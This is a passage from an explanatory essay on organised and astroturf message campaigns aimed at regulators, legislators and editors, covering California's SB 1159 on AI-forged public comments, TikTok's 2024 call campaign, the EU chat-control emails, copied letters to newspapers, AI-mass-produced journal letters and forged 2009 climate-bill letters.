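The Los Angeles Times investigation prompted environmental groups to ask California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, and the Los Angeles District Attorney to look for fraud, as Sierra Club's *Advocates Call on CA Attorney General, LA District Attorney to Investigate* (2026) describes. Twenty-two state and local politicians made a similar request to Bonta and four district attorneys in March. In their letter, which the Sierra Club sent, they asked who had paid for the campaign, whose names it had used without consent and whether anyone had broken the law, according to CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign*.

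No prosecutor had opened a formal investigation when Takemura wrote later that spring, and none appears to have announced any findings since. The lack of findings doesn't clear anyone, since the net neutrality investigation took four years. Nastri told the board in March that staff were considering a more "aggressive" way to check the emails. For future comments, the district is considering a secure portal and requiring proof that each one comes from a human.

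That could put off genuine commenters too. Kelly Hickler, a planner who co-wrote a guide to online public comment, told Planning Magazine that people may stay away if they have to give personal data, and suggested asking for something as small as a ZIP code. But a ZIP code would do little to stop a firm that already has a list of names and addresses.

### What SB 1159 bans

The state legislature acted faster than the prosecutors. Senator Christopher Cabaldon introduced SB 1159 on 18 February 2026, the day after the Los Angeles Times story appeared. Nobody voted against it at any stage, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026), and the governor signed it on 30 September.

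GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026) reproduces the bill's final text, most of which amends California's laws on public records, open meetings, rulemaking and environmental review to specify that a "person" or "member of the public" does not include an AI system. According to the committee's analysis, no government agency currently treats AI systems as people, so the bill's effect is "not entirely clear".

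In June, the committee added a stronger provision, a new section of the Government Code that forbids anyone to knowingly use AI to falsely represent that a natural person submitted information to a government agency or otherwise engaged with one. Another amendment protects people who use AI for their own messages, as long as they don't send more than an ordinary person would. The table shows how these provisions apply to a campaign's emails.

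| | AI used | No AI used |
|---|---|---|
| The named sender agreed | Allowed, in ordinary volumes | Not covered |
| The named sender never agreed | Banned, if done knowingly | Not covered |

If what CiviClick says about AI is true, SB 1159 would not have covered the South Coast campaign even if every email had been forged. It also would not have covered a firm that copied names from stolen records and attached the same sentence to each, as happened in 2017. Other laws, such as those on identity theft, might apply in both cases. California's law on undisclosed bots probably wouldn't, because the committee describes it as covering attempts to sell something or to influence how people vote in an election, and a regulator's vote is not an election.

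The word "knowingly" also gives some protection to sponsors who leave the work to a chain of contractors, as the broadband companies did in 2017. The new section sets no penalty of its own, and nothing in SB 1159 requires a campaign to reveal who organised it or who paid. Senator Christopher Cabaldon said in his office's *Bill to Stop AI Bots from Flooding Public Comment Moves Forward* that "Public comment is not for sale in California," but a company can still pay for 20,000 emails without telling the regulator, provided the senders agree.

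Agencies may find the law difficult to use even against the campaigns it covers. It lets them check for AI with the detection tools that another California law requires large AI developers to provide. As the committee describes that law, the tools must recognise audio, images and video, which makes them of little use for checking emails. The First Amendment Coalition and Oakland Privacy, the bill's two registered opponents, also asked how officials would decide that a comment came from an AI without interrogating the commenter. Oakland Privacy pointed out that Californians may comment at local meetings under an alias, and that advocates legitimately send comments in bulk.

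Cabaldon has a broader worry that the law barely addresses. He told Planning Magazine that public comment depends on "some friction, some effort", and that he can't tell what matters to people once AI reduces the effort to zero. AI-written emails from real, consenting people pose the same problem, but SB 1159 protects those emails. The legislature had a good reason not to ban them, because a ban would hurt people who need help to write, including some with disabilities.

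### The Bay Area, Ohio and Knoxville

The evidence of forgery is stronger in a smaller campaign in the San Francisco Bay Area. The Bay Area Air District has a rule that would gradually replace gas water heaters with electric ones in 2.8 million homes. The Bay Area Council, a business group, organised a "Common Sense Coalition" that sent emails about the district's rules through Speak4, another platform that advertises AI. The San Francisco Chronicle found at least 10 people who had not consented to emails sent in their names, CleanTechnica reports. One of them, Anthony Clewis, said, "This was forged. I never wrote the letter."

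Green (2026) reports in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* that at least 85 letters were sent through the firm. Ten denials among that many letters are much stronger evidence than three among 20,000. In spring 2026 the district's staff recommended delaying the rule by a year, and the Council claimed victory. As at South Coast, nobody has shown that the letters were the reason.

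Green also found that the oil company Chevron, a member of the Council, gave the group about $150,000 between April and June 2026, during the group's campaign against the rule. The Council did not answer questions about what the money was for. Takemura dates the Speak4 emails to 2025, so the payment is poor evidence that Chevron paid for the forged letters, though it may have supported the wider campaign.

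Ohio has had similar trouble with comments that attack clean energy and promote fossil fuels. SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026) reports that regulators there have done little about comments submitted under the names of people who apparently never authorised them or don't exist. Catherine Turcer of Common Cause Ohio, a group that promotes public participation, fears that the fake comments will continue if officials ignore them.

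A campaign in Knoxville, Tennessee, went badly even though it asked people for their consent. In July 2026 a new non-profit called Neighbors for Strong Communities texted residents asking them to support Flock, a company whose cameras read car licence plates, and offered to draft their emails to officials with AI. One resident, Ashley Smith, noticed that the tool would write an email only if she said she favoured the cameras (Sledge, 2026, *Facing Outraged Residents, Flock Got Help From Group That Uses AI*). She wrote her own email instead, telling officials and a local blog that the company was manufacturing "fake neighbors".

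The text message revealed little about who was behind it. On its website, Neighbors for Strong Communities said that Flock contributed its experience as a partner, while the non-profit designed and ran the campaign independently. The county commission voted in August to cancel Flock's contract. Residents were already angry about the cameras, so the commission might have canceled it anyway. But the campaign prompted at least one resident to write to officials in opposition, as the liquor industry's coupons had in 1986.

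## Two floods of messages to legislators: TikTok users in 2024 and the EU message-scanning bill in 2025

A campaign can anger legislators even if its senders are real and the organiser hides nothing. In March 2024 the video app TikTok asked its American users to phone Congress, and by the next day aides were telling reporters that the calls had backfired. In 2025 a Danish programmer's website helped Europeans email politicians about a bill to scan private messages for child abuse material, and EU governments dropped a planned vote on it. Many of the politicians in both cases had probably made up their minds before the messages arrived, so the messages may not explain why the first campaign seemed to fail and the second seemed to work.

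### TikTok asks its users to call

On 5 March 2024, Republican Mike Gallagher and Democrat Raja Krishnamoorthi, who led the House committee on competition with China, introduced a bill that gave TikTok's Chinese parent company, ByteDance, about six months to sell the app or see it banned in the United States. Platformer's *A new TikTok ban gains steam* reports that the bill also let the president ban other apps owned by foreign adversaries. US officials had long warned that China could use TikTok to spy on Americans or influence them, which TikTok denied.

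The next evening, TikTok began showing users a notice warning of a "total ban". According to Axios' *Furious Congress plows forward with TikTok bill after user revolt* (2024), users typed in their ZIP code, and the app directed them to phone their representative and "tell them to vote NO".

By Thursday some offices had received as many as 50 calls, according to Semafor's *TikTok campaign against ban backfires* (2024). Representative Chip Roy of Texas spoke of "thousands" of callers in Fox Business' *Congress getting ‘thousands’ of phone calls from youth after TikTok bill*. Staff can leave emails for later, but they have to answer calls as they come in. Fifty calls at three minutes each take two and a half hours, even though 50 messages is a small number for an office that gets 1,000 or more in a week. One senior Democratic aide told Axios that their office had turned its phones off and might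 therefore miss constituents who needed urgent help.

The callers included students, business owners and one person who threatened suicide if the app went away. Hypebot's *TikTok's call to overwhelm Congress backfires* reports that some staff thought the callers ill-informed or suspected a prank, and some described "teenagers and old people" who were on the app all day. But some users had the kind of local story that staff say they want, and an office that had switched off its phones would not have heard it. In Axios' *My livelihood at stake* (2024), Emily Swift, who owns a film-developing lab in Connecticut, says about 80% of her customers found her on TikTok.

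On Thursday afternoon the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the bill 50 to 0. The full House passed it 352 to 65 on 13 March. TikTok then asked its users to phone their senators, according to NTD's *TikTok Urges Users to Call Congress After House Passes Bill* (2024). Congress passed a revised version in April as part of a foreign aid package, and President Biden signed it.

### Did the calls backfire?

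The claim that the calls backfired comes mostly from unnamed aides. A senior Republican aide told Axios that the campaign was "backfiring as members are livid about all the calls and misinformation". Semafor cites a Politico report that the calls had enraged previously undecided legislators. It would be a real backlash if that anger led those legislators to vote for the bill, but neither report names one who did so. Aides who had to answer the phones also had a motive to say the calls were backfiring.

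The timing suggests that the bill would have passed the committee anyway. It had sponsors from both parties, and the White House and the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, soon backed it. The committee voted two days after the bill was introduced, which is very fast for Congress. A tie would have stopped the bill, so the calls could have changed the committee's decision only if at least 25 of the 50 members had planned to vote no on Wednesday and changed their minds by Thursday afternoon. Some members may have been undecided, but it is hard to believe that 25 were.

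A unanimous vote can't reveal much of a backlash in any case, because a member who already meant to vote yes has no way to vote yes more strongly. It is better evidence that the calls did not help TikTok. Suppose they had moved votes by 11 percentage points, the lower of Bergan's estimates for the anti-bullying calls in Michigan. Each member would have had about an 11% chance of voting no, and the chance that none of the 50 did so would be

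0.89⁵⁰ ≈ 0.003, or 0.3%.

Members follow their leaders and each other, so this figure is too low, but an effect of that size still looks unlikely. The calls also began the night before the vote, which left members little time to reconsider. The calls may have swayed more members in the full House, where 65 voted no, but nobody has measured that.

TikTok repeated the tactic with the Senate a week later, so either it did not believe the first round had backfired or it saw no better option.

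### When the calls became an argument for the bill

The calls did hurt TikTok in another way, by supporting the sponsors' case for the bill. They had argued partly that a company under Chinese influence could use its app to sway American politics, and TikTok had just used its app to get large numbers of Americans to phone Congress. Gallagher told reporters that the calls "almost" proved the sponsors' point. Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the committee's chair, said the campaign had "only exposed" how far TikTok could manipulate people.

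The sponsors overstated this argument. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Gallagher, Krishnamoorthi Issue Statement on TikTok's Intimidation Campaign* (2024) says TikTok was targeting users by location and presents this as an example of the privacy problem the bill would solve. Axios had to correct a similar claim, because users had entered their own ZIP codes, as they would on a charity's website. The statement also says many users reported having to call before they could get into the app. If that is true, some of them may have called only to get rid of the notice.

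Gallagher called the phrase "total ban" "an outright lie", since ByteDance could keep TikTok available by selling it. TikTok replied that the bill had a "predetermined outcome", and Platformer reported that observers expected China to block a sale. TikTok was therefore presenting a reasonable prediction as a provision of the bill. Users who called because of the notice may not have known that the bill allowed a sale.

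Anthony Clark, a video creator who called, told Axios that an office getting so many calls that they become annoying should consider that the issue matters to its constituents. That argument is weaker because the callers hadn't all decided to call on their own. TikTok said it had 170 million American users, so even 50 calls to each of the 435 House offices would be about 22,000 calls, or one for every 8,000 users. The sponsors complained that the notice had gone to "an unknown number of users", and without that number an office can't tell whether 50 calls is a strong response or a weak one.

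TikTok organised the calls openly. The notice appeared in its own app, and offices knew within hours who was behind the calls. This openness did not protect the campaign, because the sponsors' complaint was that TikTok could organise one like it. Techdirt's *When Viral Advocacy Fails* argues that sending users "to scream at Congress" was a poor choice given the hostility behind this bill. If a small business association had asked Swift to call, Gallagher could not have used her call as evidence against TikTok's owners.

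### A Danish programmer's website

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a law against child sexual abuse that could have forced messaging services to scan users' messages, including end-to-end encrypted ones, which only the sender and recipient can read. Critics call the proposal "Chat Control". The European Parliament and the Council, where member states' governments vote, must both approve it before it becomes law. Denmark took over the Council's presidency in July 2025 and made the proposal a priority.

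This embarrassed a Danish software engineer, who gives his name only as Joachim. He built Fight Chat Control, a website that lists each country's position and helps visitors email their politicians. He says he pays for it himself, takes no donations and has no ties to any party or organisation.

The site prepares an email in the visitor's browser, and the visitor sends it from her own account. The site keeps no copy and does not track visitors, so Joachim has no count of the emails sent. An office can't block them all by blocking one sender, as it could with a platform that sends from its own address, but it also can't easily check where a sender lives.

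Two people who had seen such emails arrive discussed them at FOSDEM 2026, a conference for open-source software developers. In the talk *How to engage with policymakers as civil society*, an assistant to a member of the European Parliament (MEP) said that the campaign "very much moved the European Parliament" across the political spectrum. Some offices had treated the emails much like spam and filtered them out. She told the audience they could get past such a filter by changing the subject line, and that her own office replied only to messages in its constituents' language.

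Marcel Kolaja, a former MEP who now works for the digital rights group Access Now, said at the same event that a thousand similar messages would make a member who wants to be re-elected pay attention. Most congressional staff view repeated messages less favourably. But both speakers sympathised with the senders and were encouraging a friendly audience to write again, and nobody on the panel represented the offices that had filtered out the emails.

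The panel also said that when an MEP's office receives a death threat, it forwards the email to Parliament's security team, which may block every address at the sender's email provider unless the provider is large. A single threat can therefore block polite messages from other people who use the same provider.

### Germany's refusal

EU interior ministers were due to vote on the Danish version of the bill on 14 October 2025. Under the Council's voting rules, at least four governments representing more than 35% of the EU's population can block a law. Germany has nearly 19% of the population, so its decision mattered far more than most other governments'.

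In early October Germany declined to support the proposal, and the vote was called off. Patrick Breyer's *Citizen Protest Halts Chat Control; Breyer Celebrates Major Victory for Digital Privacy* credits public protest for this. Breyer, a former Pirate Party MEP and a longtime opponent of the bill, says the Social Democrats held firm against it when faced with "a wave of calls and emails". Jens Spahn, the conservatives' leader in the German parliament, compared scanning chats without suspicion to opening everyone's letters to look for something illegal.

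But Germany had taken much the same position long before Joachim built his site. According to a Bundestag motion, the government came out against compulsory scanning of encrypted messages in April 2023, after some hesitation, and with Germany there were enough opponents to block it. The emails were also only part of the protest in 2025, and Breyer credits scientists and organisations as well as the people who called and wrote. The refusal may not have been firm, either. Jungle World, a German weekly, wrote that the government still seemed interested in a form of monitoring that would make secure encryption impossible.

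Opposition also came from parties that agree on little. The Bundestag's *Stenografischer Bericht* (2025) lists a 9 October debate on Germany's "no", which the far-right AfD requested, and motions on the bill from the Greens and the Left. In Denmark, members of eight parties and one independent asked the justice minister in September to explain why he supported the proposal. Their question, in Folketinget's *Samrådsspørgsmål I* (2025), cites the country's Data Ethics Council and several professors but does not mention emails from the public.

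Joachim writes that several governments changed their stance "following citizen pressure". Some may have changed after the pressure, but Germany's case shows why timing alone doesn't prove that the pressure caused the change. At most, the emails probably kept a wavering German government to its earlier position. That could still have been decisive, and it is easier than converting an opponent.

### Where the scanning bill stands

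EU governments agreed on a weaker version of the bill on 26 November 2025, according to Thüringer Landtag's *Schutz der Bürgerrechte in Thüringen* (2025). This version dropped the explicit duty to scan, but *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (Tsai, 2025) quotes critics who said it would still pressure companies to scan "voluntarily".

By then Joachim's site had become a tool for established groups. Mozilla Foundation's *Tell the EU* sent supporters there, as did Patrick Breyer's *Chat Control 1.0*, which opposed extending a separate, temporary law that let companies choose to scan unencrypted messages. In March 2026 Parliament rejected one part of the scheme by a single vote, according to a statement by Breyer that Tsai also quotes, and the law expired in April. The emails may have decided such a close vote, but so may anything else that swayed a single MEP, such as a conversation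 with a colleague.

The campaigners lost the next round. In July, as supporters of the temporary law tried to revive it, DFRI (2026), a Swedish digital rights group, passed on the text of a ready-made email from the site. In the vote that followed, 314 MEPs opposed the law and 276 supported it, yet it passed, a result Fazi complains about in *EU Chat Control extension is an insult to democracy*. It presumably passed because rejecting a law at second reading takes 361 votes, a majority of all 720 MEPs. Encrypted services such as WhatsApp and Signal remain exempt, according to Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026).

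Negotiators have also provisionally left encrypted messages out of the permanent law, according to *Encryption in the EU Chat Control talks* (2026). They still disagree about voluntary scanning. At least nine governments want companies to be free to look for known and new abuse images and for adults grooming children. Parliament wants to limit searches to known material and specific users. Rudl (2026), in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*, adds that Parliament wants a judge to approve the searches, and that the governments may try to bypass its negotiators. On 2 December, Reuter (2026) reported in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* that important points remained open and that the talks were due to finish on 8 December.

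The campaigners have for now avoided mandatory scanning, which they feared most, but voluntary scanning, which they also oppose, is legal until April 2028. Parliament's 2023 position already limited scanning orders to a last resort that needed a judge's approval, so the emails, as in Germany, supported people who were already resisting.

### Why only one method became an argument

Who sent the messages does not explain the difference between the two campaigns. Both relied on real people who had to phone or email legislators themselves, and nobody has shown that either used invented names on any scale. Some of TikTok's callers were too young to vote, and some of the people who emailed MEPs were not their constituents.

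The organiser's connection to the policy mattered more than openness about who was behind the campaign. TikTok put its name on everything, yet it got an angrier response than Joachim, who withheld his surname. TikTok was defending its own business against a bill about its power over users, and it used that power to do so. An MEP who was sick of emails from Joachim's site could filter them out, but could hardly cite them as a reason to scan private messages.

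The legislators' starting positions probably affected the results even more. Joachim's supporters wrote to a Parliament that could split by one vote and to governments, enough of which already opposed the bill to block it, while TikTok's users phoned a committee that was about to vote 50–0. A more popular organiser would probably have lost there too, though it might have caused less anger.

An AI company could easily repeat TikTok's mistake. If its chatbot urged users to write to Congress against a law on AI persuasion, the law's supporters would quote the chatbot's messages in the debate.

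## Letter campaigns aimed at editors and journalists

Editors have no constituents, so they have less reason than legislators to care how many people wrote. They choose which letters to print, and a single printed letter puts an organiser's argument in front of all their readers. Copies are also harder for editors to spot, because a campaign can send one to each of 100 newspapers, whereas form letters to a senator all reach the same office, where staff can see that they match.

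Authorship matters more to a newspaper than to a congressional office. The office can correctly record a sender's opinion from a form letter, but a newspaper that prints the letter tells readers that the sender wrote it.

Some campaigns supply letters for publication, while others try to change what journalists report, usually by complaining about an article or broadcast. Letters for publication do best when each editor doesn't know about the other copies, whereas complaints are meant to arrive in bulk.

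### President Bush's "genuine leadership"

In January 2003 bloggers noticed that newspapers around the United States had printed the same letter under different names. It opened by praising President Bush for "demonstrating genuine leadership" on the economy. The technology journalist Declan McCullagh told the radio programme On the Media that the bloggers searched Google for phrases from the letter and found more copies, which came from a Republican Party website.

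Casto (2003), in *GOP's Got Green Thumb for Astroturf*, explains that the website rewarded people for sending its letters to newspapers. They earned five "GOPoints" for each letter and two more if the newspaper printed it. A mouse pad required 95 points, or 19 letters if none were printed. One man in Ohio had sent 40 to 50 letters. The prizes probably weren't the main attraction, though. A woman in Kentucky said she could have bought her mouse pad for 79 cents and was more excited about having "a voice in my government".

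Counts of the printed letters vary widely. McCullagh found about a dozen. An opinion article in the Christian Science Monitor, *Faking the voice of the people*, cites a blog's figure of nearly 75 newspapers, a count that may include edited versions.

Some editors failed to notice duplicate letters sent to their own paper. The Detroit News printed two nearly identical letters a week apart. According to Weiser (2003), in *Letter Imperfect*, the Boston Globe had run four of the party's letters by the time a reader pointed one out. Jarrett House North's *A postscript to astroturf* (2003) reports that the Atlanta Journal-Constitution printed the "genuine leadership" letter again after bloggers had exposed it. The online magazine Salon recognized the letters more easily because it received dozens, and its staff threw them out. Rosenberg (2003), in *How green was my astroturf?*, says that the shared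 opening line gave them away, as did the recipient's formal address at the top, which hardly anyone includes in an email.

The Globe then decided to confirm who wrote any letter that might be part of a campaign, according to PR Watch's *“Canned PR Material” Not Welcome*. The New York Times told Weiser that its editors already phoned everyone whose letter they wanted to print, but that no method was foolproof. Editors also warned each other through an email list with some 600 subscribers. Letters ghostwritten by Bush's re-election campaign still appeared in at least 60 newspapers in 2004, according to Sheldon Rampton of PR Watch.

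### The soldiers' letters from Kirkuk

In September 2003 the Globe prominently published a letter about grateful crowds and a rebuilt fire department under the name of Adam Connell, a 20-year-old soldier in the Iraqi city of Kirkuk. CBS News' *Letters From Iraq, But From Whom?* reports that Connell did not write it. The Globe's new rule covered letters that looked like they could be part of a campaign, and a letter from a single soldier to his home town probably didn't.

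The Olympian, a newspaper in Washington State, discovered the campaign when its editorial page editor received a second letter, remembered the first and found that only the signatures differed, according to CNN's *Pentagon Denies Orchestrated PR Campaign* (2003). The paper had a policy against form letters and printed neither. It passed them to Gannett News Service, which found the same letter in 11 newspapers.

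The Olympian was somewhat lucky to have two letters to compare. King (2003), in *Many soldiers, same letter*, reports that one of the two soldiers, Alex Marois, had gone to high school in Olympia but no longer thought of it as home, and his stepmother said he was puzzled that his letter had gone there.

Gannett reached seven soldiers, directly or through their families, and none said he had written the letter. Six agreed with it. One of them, Christopher Shelton, said his platoon sergeant had handed it round and asked the men to sign if they agreed. Another, Shawn Grueser, had not signed anything. He had talked to a military public affairs officer for what he thought was a press release, and said the letter made it look "like you cheated on a test". The seventh, Nick Deaconson, was in hospital with shrapnel wounds and asked "What letter?" when his father congratulated him on it.

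The Pentagon at first denied organising a campaign. The battalion's commander, Lieutenant Colonel Dominic Caraccilo, then took responsibility, and the Army said 500 copies had gone out, according to King's follow-up, *Officer was the one behind 500 letters* (2003). Caraccilo said he wanted to share his unit's pride in its work with people at home. The 11 newspapers Gannett found would be about 2% of 500, though its search could easily have missed small papers.

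The campaign hid both its organiser and the source of its text, and in at least two cases it used a man's name without his agreement. Even the signatures are doubtful evidence of consent. Conason (2003), in *Joe Conason's Journal*, asks what the soldiers would have told their commanding officer if they had disagreed. Shelton, at least, seems to have meant it, since he called the letter "dead accurate" when a reporter phoned him, but he was still in the Army at the time.

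The exposure may also have hurt soldiers who wrote their own letters. Conason quotes David Clinch of CNN, who doubted he would now trust a newspaper letter from a soldier in Iraq. That is only one journalist's reaction, but it resembles the South Carolina politician's complaint that fake emails had made him suspicious of real ones.

### Which letters get printed

Gastel (2013) cites a journal article for four principles that editors seem to follow: a letter should address a topic already under discussion, be short, be lively, and have good grammar and style. A professional can meet all four more easily than most readers can. Gary Schneeberger, a former newspaper editor, helped write the sample paragraphs for the conservative Christian group Focus on the Family.

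Editors also seem to want letters that disagree with them. During the 2008 presidential election, Butler and Schofield, in *Were newspapers more interested in pro-Obama letters to the editor in 2008?*, sent letters to 100 major US newspapers. The papers showed more interest in letters supporting John McCain than in those supporting Barack Obama, and were most likely to be interested in letters for the candidate they had not endorsed. By contrast, elected officials in the survey experiments that Bergan describes gave lower ratings to constituents who disagreed with them. An organiser might therefore have more success writing to a newspaper that opposes their position than to a legislator who does.

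Some editors don't mind organised letters. Judie Kleinmaier of The Capital Times in Wisconsin had printed one that also appeared in other papers, and told the Columbia Journalism Review that she would not reject a letter just because she suspected an agenda. Another editor, quoted by Trudy Lieberman in the same magazine, received astroturf letters every day and found them easy to spot by their "corporate marketing department style". He thought public relations firms kept sending them because they worked, and he found through a Google search that many small papers were running them.

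The Christian Science Monitor's *In letters to the editor, too many copycats?* reported in 2005 that the liberal group MoveOn had generated nearly 60,000 letters defending the Senate filibuster, a delaying tactic that lets a minority block votes. MoveOn's advocacy director, Ben Brandzel, estimated that newspapers printed one in five, or about 12,000. That seems high. Focus on the Family's opposing campaign produced at least 31 printed letters, and newspapers printed at least 45 letters using MoveOn's exact words in a later campaign about Iraq. Those counts miss letters whose senders reworded the text, but they are far below 12,000.

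MoveOn did not tell people to copy its talking points, but its software stopped identical letters from going to the same newspaper. The same check would have prevented the duplicate letters that alerted the Olympian.

Schneeberger and Brandzel both defended copying. Schneeberger argued that newspapers quote a president's speech as the president's own words and put a reporter's byline on stories that an editor has largely rewritten. Brandzel judged a letter by whether its signer believed it, and objected to the soldiers' letters because some of the men hadn't known about them.

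The editors said they usually phone to ask whether the person wrote the letter. Someone who copied it must then admit it or lie. Congressional offices rarely call, so people who send them form letters rarely face that choice. In 2005, California's penal code made it a misdemeanour to sign somebody else's name to a letter to a newspaper. That offence doesn't depend on using AI, unlike the state's new law on messages to government agencies.

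Form letters can also backfire by keeping a subject off the letters page altogether. The Herald's *Turf toe* (2005) reports that by August 2005 a newspaper in Washington State had received "dozens and dozens" of letters about John Roberts's nomination to the Supreme Court. It had printed none, which it blamed on form letters. The letters in the first wave all opened with the same sentence opposing Roberts.

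A podcaster who reads listeners' emails aloud makes much the same choice as a letters editor, but she often has nobody to phone the senders and no mailing list of 600 colleagues who can warn her.

### Emails meant to change coverage

In October 2004 the BMJ, a British medical journal, published an article by the psychiatrist Derek Summerfield accusing the Israeli army of violating the Geneva Convention in Gaza. HonestReporting, which campaigns against what it sees as anti-Israel media bias, asked its readers to complain and gave them a link to email the acting editor, Kamran Abbasi.

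*Perils of criticising Israel* (Sabbagh, 2009) analysed 971 emails that Abbasi received. It found direct evidence that 210 of them (22%) drew on HonestReporting's website, and the senders of a third of those had added few or no words of their own. The true share could be higher, since some people will have used their own words. Several senders complained to the BMJ about an article that the same web page had criticised but that had appeared in a different journal, *Diabetes Voice*. A third of the 971 emails were largely or entirely abusive.

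Sabbagh is not a neutral analyst. He disclosed that his father was Palestinian and that he had been a target of such pressure. His article had no external peer review. The Jewish Chronicle's *Dear Editor of the British Medical Journal* asked whether anyone had checked that the emails he quoted were representative. It also pointed out that Israel faces almost constant criticism, so any attempt to silence its critics was not working well.

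The campaign failed to silence the BMJ. The Jerusalem Post reports that in 2009 the journal published Sabbagh's analysis with several other articles on the subject, and that its editors said they would "ignore" orchestrated email campaigns about politics. Jonathan Freedland, a journalist and one of the contributors, thought the journal should "grow a thicker skin", because any controversial topic now brings a flood of emails. Two years later the BMJ faced another campaign, over articles about the false link between the MMR vaccine and autism. Godlee (2011) stood by the articles in *Journal responds to email barrage*.

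Two smaller publications gave in to protests. The publisher of Diabetes Voice apologised for an article about diabetic Palestinians, and its editor resigned. The other, World Medicine, was a British magazine for doctors. In 1981 it published a column by Sabbagh about a massacre of Palestinian villagers in 1948. Protest organisers asked doctors to return their copies unopened and said they would ask drug companies to stop advertising. By Sabbagh's account, the publisher's response led the editor to resign and the magazine to close. If so, the threat to the magazine's income may have mattered far more than the letters.

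HonestReporting also targeted CNN. Sabbagh quotes its boast that readers had sent the network's executives up to 6,000 emails a day, "effectively paralyzing their internal e-mail system". This is the group's own account, and it describes disruption but no change in what CNN broadcast.

These cases show editors resisting and publishers giving way, but without a comparison group they can't show how often complaints change coverage or how often they make journalists less receptive to the people complaining. An experiment could measure both. In 2014 Graves, Nyhan and Reifler randomly assigned 1,689 political reporters at 82 US newspapers to groups that received different messages about fact-checking or to a control group. The same design would work for organised complaints.

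### Letters written by AI

In 2003 McCullagh described a political party's programmer who was working on software to build letters from stock paragraphs, with members able to choose an angry, sarcastic or polite tone. McCullagh thought editors might eventually have to phone letter writers and quiz them about their wording. Current AI models can write letters without stock paragraphs, so searching for a suspicious phrase, which exposed the Bush letter, will often find nothing.

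The fullest evidence on AI-written letters comes from scientific journals, which publish readers' criticisms of earlier papers. In 2025 Carlos Chaccour and colleagues received a letter criticising their malaria research. *The crisis of manufactured scholarship* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the letter accused them of ignoring earlier findings that were in fact their own. The letter's author had published no letters in 2024 and more than 80 in 2025. *Robot pen pals*, by Chaccour, Arrondo and colleagues, then examined the records of more than 730,000 letters published since 2005.

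Researchers found a small group of newcomers who had suddenly joined the top 5% of letter writers between 2023 and 2025. The number of authors who published ten or more letters in their first year rose by 376% after chatbots became popular. *Pandora's Box*, a summary of the research, says that the group published letters in 1,930 journals, including 175 letters in the Lancet. The timing suggests that AI was involved, but doesn't prove that a chatbot wrote any particular letter. In early 2025, the journal Neurosurgical Review retracted 129 letters and commentaries that it suspected were mass-produced with AI.

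Most of these authors seem to want to add publications to their CVs rather than promote a cause, but their letters show what editors have to screen for. The editor-in-chief of the medical journal PRiMER first became suspicious of one letter because he or she knew the paper it criticized, and the letter was unusually harsh and repeated limitations that the paper had admitted. The letter's authors stated that they had not used AI, and the editors ran three AI detectors on it, Medical Dialogues reports.

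Pandey suggests flagging anyone who publishes more than ten letters in their first year and whose letters outnumber their original research by more than five to one. An editor would then take a closer look, since some honest statisticians write a lot of letters. This rule could catch one person sending 80 letters, but it would miss an advocacy campaign in which many people send one each.

Pandey also wants journals to print each critical letter alongside a reply from the researchers it criticises. That would help readers judge a bad argument whether a chatbot, a campaign or an individual wrote it. It would help less in a newspaper, where a letter praising a president's tax plan matters partly because a neighbour appears to have written it.

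## What happens when a hidden sponsor is exposed

In June 2009 Tom Perriello, a first-term congressman from Virginia, received five forged letters about a climate bill, purportedly from the Charlottesville branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation. A temporary worker at Bonner & Associates, a Washington firm that collects letters for lobbying campaigns, had forged all five on his first day. The firm was working for the coal industry.

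The case shows what a campaign can lose when people find out who was behind it. Researchers have also studied exposure on a smaller scale, by telling participants in experiments that a seemingly independent group was a front for someone else.

### Forged letters about a climate bill

The bill, usually called Waxman-Markey, would have limited greenhouse gas emissions and required companies to hold allowances for them. The American Coalition for Clean Coal Electricity, a trade association, wanted changes that would hold down electricity prices. It paid a public relations firm, the Hawthorn Group, which hired Bonner & Associates around 10 June for $43,500 to collect letters from groups representing veterans, minorities and older people.

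Mother Jones' *Inside Bonner’s Climate Letter Forgeries* (2009) reports that the contract was only verbal. In an email headed "Ready to Rumble", Hawthorn named seven Democrats it thought might vote against the bill under pressure, and asked for five letters from each of their districts. The price for those 35 letters was about $1,240 each. Bonner & Associates delivered 58, which lowered it to $750, still far more than the 49 cents a comment the broadband industry spent in 2017. A letter from a local organisation seems to give the view of all its members, and the legislator may already know and trust the group. Perriello said he regularly phoned many such groups for their views.

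In *Testimony of Steve Miller* (2009), the coalition's president told Congress that Bonner & Associates had admitted 12 of the 58 letters were false, and that the coalition's lawyers doubted two more. Roll Call's *investigators find another forged climate change letter* (2009) also gives a total of at least 14, which would be nearly a quarter of everything the firm sent. The letters went to three Democrats from swing districts: Perriello, and Representatives Dahlkemper and Carney of Pennsylvania.

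The worker who forged the letters took some trouble to make them look real. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *forged pr firm letters faked grass roots lobby against climate bill* (2009) describes a letter written in the name of Creciendo Juntos, a network that works on issues facing Charlottesville's Hispanic community. It had the network's real logo and the signature of an "Asst Member Coordinator" who did not exist. Another letter was written in the name of a closed branch of the American Association of University Women. It used a former branch president's home address and the name of the branch's historian, who was dead.

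These letters had a hidden sponsor, and their named senders had never agreed to them. The reaction therefore doesn't show how people would have treated the other 44 letters, which the coalition's lawyers verified, if people had learned only that coal companies had paid a firm to collect the letters.

### Who knew before the vote

Managers at Bonner & Associates discovered the forgeries a few days before the House voted on the bill, and fired the worker. Most of the dates below come from *Fraudulent Letters Opposing Clean Energy Legislation* (2010), the transcript of an October 2009 hearing of the House Select Committee on Energy Independence and Global Warming.

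| Date in 2009 | Event |
|---|---|
| 22–23 June | Managers at Bonner & Associates discover the forgeries |
| 24 June, evening | Hawthorn tells the coal coalition |
| 26 June | The House passes the bill, 219–212 |
| 29 June | Bonner & Associates tells the Charlottesville NAACP |
| 13 July | The firm reaches staff of Perriello and Dahlkemper, by its own account |
| 31 July | The NAACP's Washington office hears from a news outlet |
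| Early August | The AAUW's national office finds a newspaper article |

Jack Bonner, the firm's founder, told the committee that the firm had wanted to reach the organisations first. But The Hill's *Coal group, grassroots firm knew of forged letters before climate vote* reports that the firm did not try to contact them until after the vote either. It apparently never contacted Carney's office.

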